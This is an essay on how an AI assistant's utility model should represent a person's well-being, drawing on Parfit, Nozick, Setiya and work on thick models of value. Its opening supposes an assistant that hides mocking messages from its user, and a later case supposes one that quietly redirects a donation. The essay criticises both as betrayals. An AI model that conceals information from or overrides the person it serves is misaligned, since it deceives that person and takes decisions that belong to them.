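Reputation usually brings jobs and invitations, which an activity model can count. In Nozick's example, people despise the man, but this has no practical effect on him. Suppose Ana's assistant handles her messages and discovers that her friends mock her paintings. If only her activities and feelings count, it should hide the messages and encourage her to keep painting. Most people would consider this a betrayal. Some would rather not know, and an assistant could ask in advance.

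Defenders of the activity model could treat "painting for friends who admire it" and "painting for friends who pretend to admire it" as different activities, but the value of painting would then depend on what the friends privately think, which is a state of the world that a diary of the painter's time would not record.

Theories of well-being disagree about whether deception harms a person who never discovers it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, considers someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. What he calls Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of life that the person can detect from the inside, so successful deception does her no harm. The Success Theory counts all her preferences about her own life, so she is worse off even if she never learns the truth.

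A child's safety raises a further difficulty because it mainly concerns somebody else's life. A smoke alarm protects a daughter while her mother sleeps. An activity model can justify the alarm by the grief a fire would bring to the mother's later days, but that is an odd explanation of why she bought it. Such a model also leads to bad choices when the danger is hidden. Suppose the water pipes contain lead, which can harm a child's development without anybody noticing, and replacing them costs \$4,000. The mother's own days would be the same whether or not she replaced them, so a model of her activities would rank a holiday above new pipes.

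The obvious fix is to include the daughter's life in what the mother values. Whether harm to the daughter also makes the mother's own life worse is a separate question. Parfit imagines an exile who never learns that an avalanche has killed one of his children. According to the Success Theory, the death is not bad for him, because his wish for the child to live isn't about his own life. But if his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his life is worse, since he wanted to be a successful parent. By that standard, a mother who knowingly left the pipes in place could have a worse life even if she never saw the damage.

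### Promises to the dead and distant forests

A poet makes her brother promise to burn her unfinished poems when she dies. After the funeral, a publisher offers him \$10,000 for them. The poet can no longer spend time on anything, so a model of her activities gives her wish no weight, and a model of her brother's activities would probably favor selling.

Whether selling harms the poet is controversial. Some supporters of the Success Theory ignore the desires of the dead. Parfit replies that they already count failures an exile will never hear about, and that death only guarantees that the person won't find out. The reply is strong against anyone who accepts the example of the exile, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only experiences can be good or bad for a person.

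The brother can have a reason to keep his word even if nothing can harm the dead. It is difficult to express this reason in a model that adds up the value of separate moments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many AI systems calculate the value of a sequence of events as

$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Burning a pile of paper takes the same ten minutes whether or not he promised to do it. The formula can distinguish the two cases only if the designer includes the old promise in the description of the present situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest formal languages for describing sequences of events, which can express such wishes more directly.

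Consider a man in Lisbon who gives \$50 a year to protect a forest in Borneo that he will never visit. An activity model might recommend that he spend the money on a day in the woods near his home instead. If he enjoys the charity's newsletter, the model can count those ten pleasant minutes, but it would rate a charity that sent the same newsletter and protected nothing just as highly. He would be furious to learn that his assistant had switched his donation to the second charity.

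The activity model is clearly wrong about what he wants, but it may be right about what benefits him. In another of Parfit's examples, someone meets a sick stranger on a journey and strongly hopes he recovers. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without the well-wisher knowing. Parfit finds it implausible that the cure makes the well-wisher's own life go better. The forest may likewise not make the man's own life go better. An assistant that acts for him should keep up the donation, but a survey of how well his life is going could reasonably leave it out.

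### When finishing is the point

Even activities can get their value from something outside the hours they take. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, calls an activity telic if it aims at an end point, as walking home and writing an essay do. Going for a walk and spending time with friends are atelic, because people can stop doing them but can't complete them.

Suppose a man has spent 300 hours writing a history of his village and needs ten more to check the references. He rates each hour of checking at 2 and each hour of walking at 5. A model that adds up ratings gives 20 points to finishing the book and 50 to ten hours of walking, so it recommends walking. It will make the same recommendation next week, and if he keeps following it, he will never finish the book.

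Giving the finished book a value of 40 solves this problem, since finishing now earns 60, but it creates another. An AI system that could write the history in a minute would also earn the 40 points and save him all 310 hours. Nozick considers a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced, and objects that such machines live our lives for us. If the man agrees, he values having written the history himself, and he can achieve that only by spending the hours.

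Setiya thinks that completing a project can have value, but that a life dominated by projects has a defect. By succeeding at a project, people end what gave them purpose and then have to find another. He recommends caring more about atelic activities, which don't aim at an endpoint. This would suit a model that values how people spend their time.

In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen replies that an activity is often only as worthwhile as its aim. An accountant who uses complex mathematics to cheat pensioners can't make the work meaningful by concentrating on the mathematics. Finished projects can also help with later ones, as when a student learns from a philosophy degree which questions are worth pursuing.

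Friendship and parenting fit neither pattern neatly. MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* quotes Setiya listing parenting among the activities without a built-in end point. Kauppinen accepts that nobody completes a friendship, but argues that each act of friendship gets its meaning from a continuing commitment. If Ana's old friend is having a bad year, she might rate an evening with livelier company higher. If an assistant kept moving her Thursdays to the livelier company, each evening would be better, but she could lose the friendship.

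### Adding states to the schedule

The natural response to all these cases is to let utility depend on states of the world as well as on activities. The model that Qi and colleagues fitted to American diaries could be extended like this:

$$U = \sum_j w_j \ln h_j + \sum_k v_k s_k$$

As before, $h_j$ is the time in activity $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Each $s_k$ is 1 if state $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $v_k$ is how much the person cares about that state. The states should cover only what an activity model can't already explain through later activities and feelings, or the model will count the same benefit twice.

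| | What later activities and feelings explain | What has to enter as a state |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | All of its value | Nothing |
| Savings | Money the owner will or might spend | Money for heirs |
| Clean air | Better health and easier outings | Other people's health |
| Legal rights | Rights she might use | Freedom she will never use |
| Reputation | Jobs and invitations | What people really think of her |
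| A child's safety | The parent's worry or grief | The child's own life |
| A promise kept after death | Trust while she is alive | The brother keeping his word |
| A distant forest | Enjoying news of it | The forest's survival |

With these states included, the model can recommend replacing the pipes and keeping the donation. The time-consuming activities stay in the first sum, so the model still rules out another film for Ana before bed. But a simple sum doesn't fit every case. The village historian values the book only if he writes it, so his state has to be "he has written the history" instead of "the history exists".

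Estimating the weights is harder. Diaries don't record what someone would give up for a forest she never visits, so a designer has to look at donations or ask. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of well-being. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did aspects of family, health, security, values and freedoms. The choices were hypothetical. Family and health also affect how people spend their days, so the weights don't show how much people value either one apart from their activities.

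A model with unlimited states can also fit any behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may prefer apples, but a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits the data just as well. That function is useless for predicting what she will buy tomorrow. A designer who adds a new state whenever the model fails will end up with a similar model, which fits past choices but doesn't help predict new ones.

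### The reasons behind a want

Even if a preference model covers both activities and states, not every satisfied preference is a benefit. Parfit imagines someone who offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. The drug gives no pleasure, and it causes pain only if you go without. If we add up satisfied desires according to their strength, the offer makes your life better, because the daily desires outweigh your milder wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds this implausible and suggests counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it.

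Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that a preference contains no information about why someone holds it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations.

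A person's reasons for saving can change what an assistant should recommend. Suppose a widower has \$20,000 in the bank, and a cleaner would cost him \$3,000 a year and save him 100 hours. If his time is worth \$35 an hour, hiring the cleaner leaves him \$500 better off each year. Recommending the cleaner is good advice if he is saving for nothing in particular. But he may be keeping the money so that he never has to ask his son for help, and paying the cleaner would use it up in less than seven years.

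A defender of utility functions could add the state "has \$20,000 in the bank" to a person's utility function and give it a high weight. This works until the person no longer needs the savings to stay independent, for example because he becomes entitled to a pension that covers any emergency. The model will still protect the savings. A goods model makes the same kind of mistake if it treats a chicken as valuable in itself, even after the household's oven breaks.

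Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support one another. In one version, by Klingefjord and coauthors, a value is what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. This excludes merely instrumental criteria, such as acquiring wealth. A language model interviewing the widower would therefore ask what his savings are for and record independence as the value. Edelman and colleagues also cite London and Heidari, who define the benefit of AI assistance in terms of Sen's functionings and capabilities instead of preferences.

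Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The widower would first judge separately how much each option helps his independence and his enjoyment of the week, then weigh these judgements against each other where he can, and then choose. Sometimes people can't fully weigh their judgements against each other. In the paper's example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A single utility number hides this, but a model that recorded it could leave the decision to the person.

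These proposals would give a time-aware model better grounds for predicting what someone wants when her circumstances change, but the model would still need its account of time. A designer who knows that Ana values being a loyal friend can't infer from that alone how many evenings a month it requires, or whether a phone call would do. The designer would still need to know how long things take, what else Ana could do with the hours, and how she trades off loyalty against sleep.

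The evidence that thick models improve advice is also thin. In Klingefjord and coauthors' study, participants discussed questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for collective decisions, but it doesn't show that an assistant would serve one person better if it knew her values. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical". They leave open whether such values can reliably guide an AI agent and how to tell real help with moral decisions from subtle manipulation.
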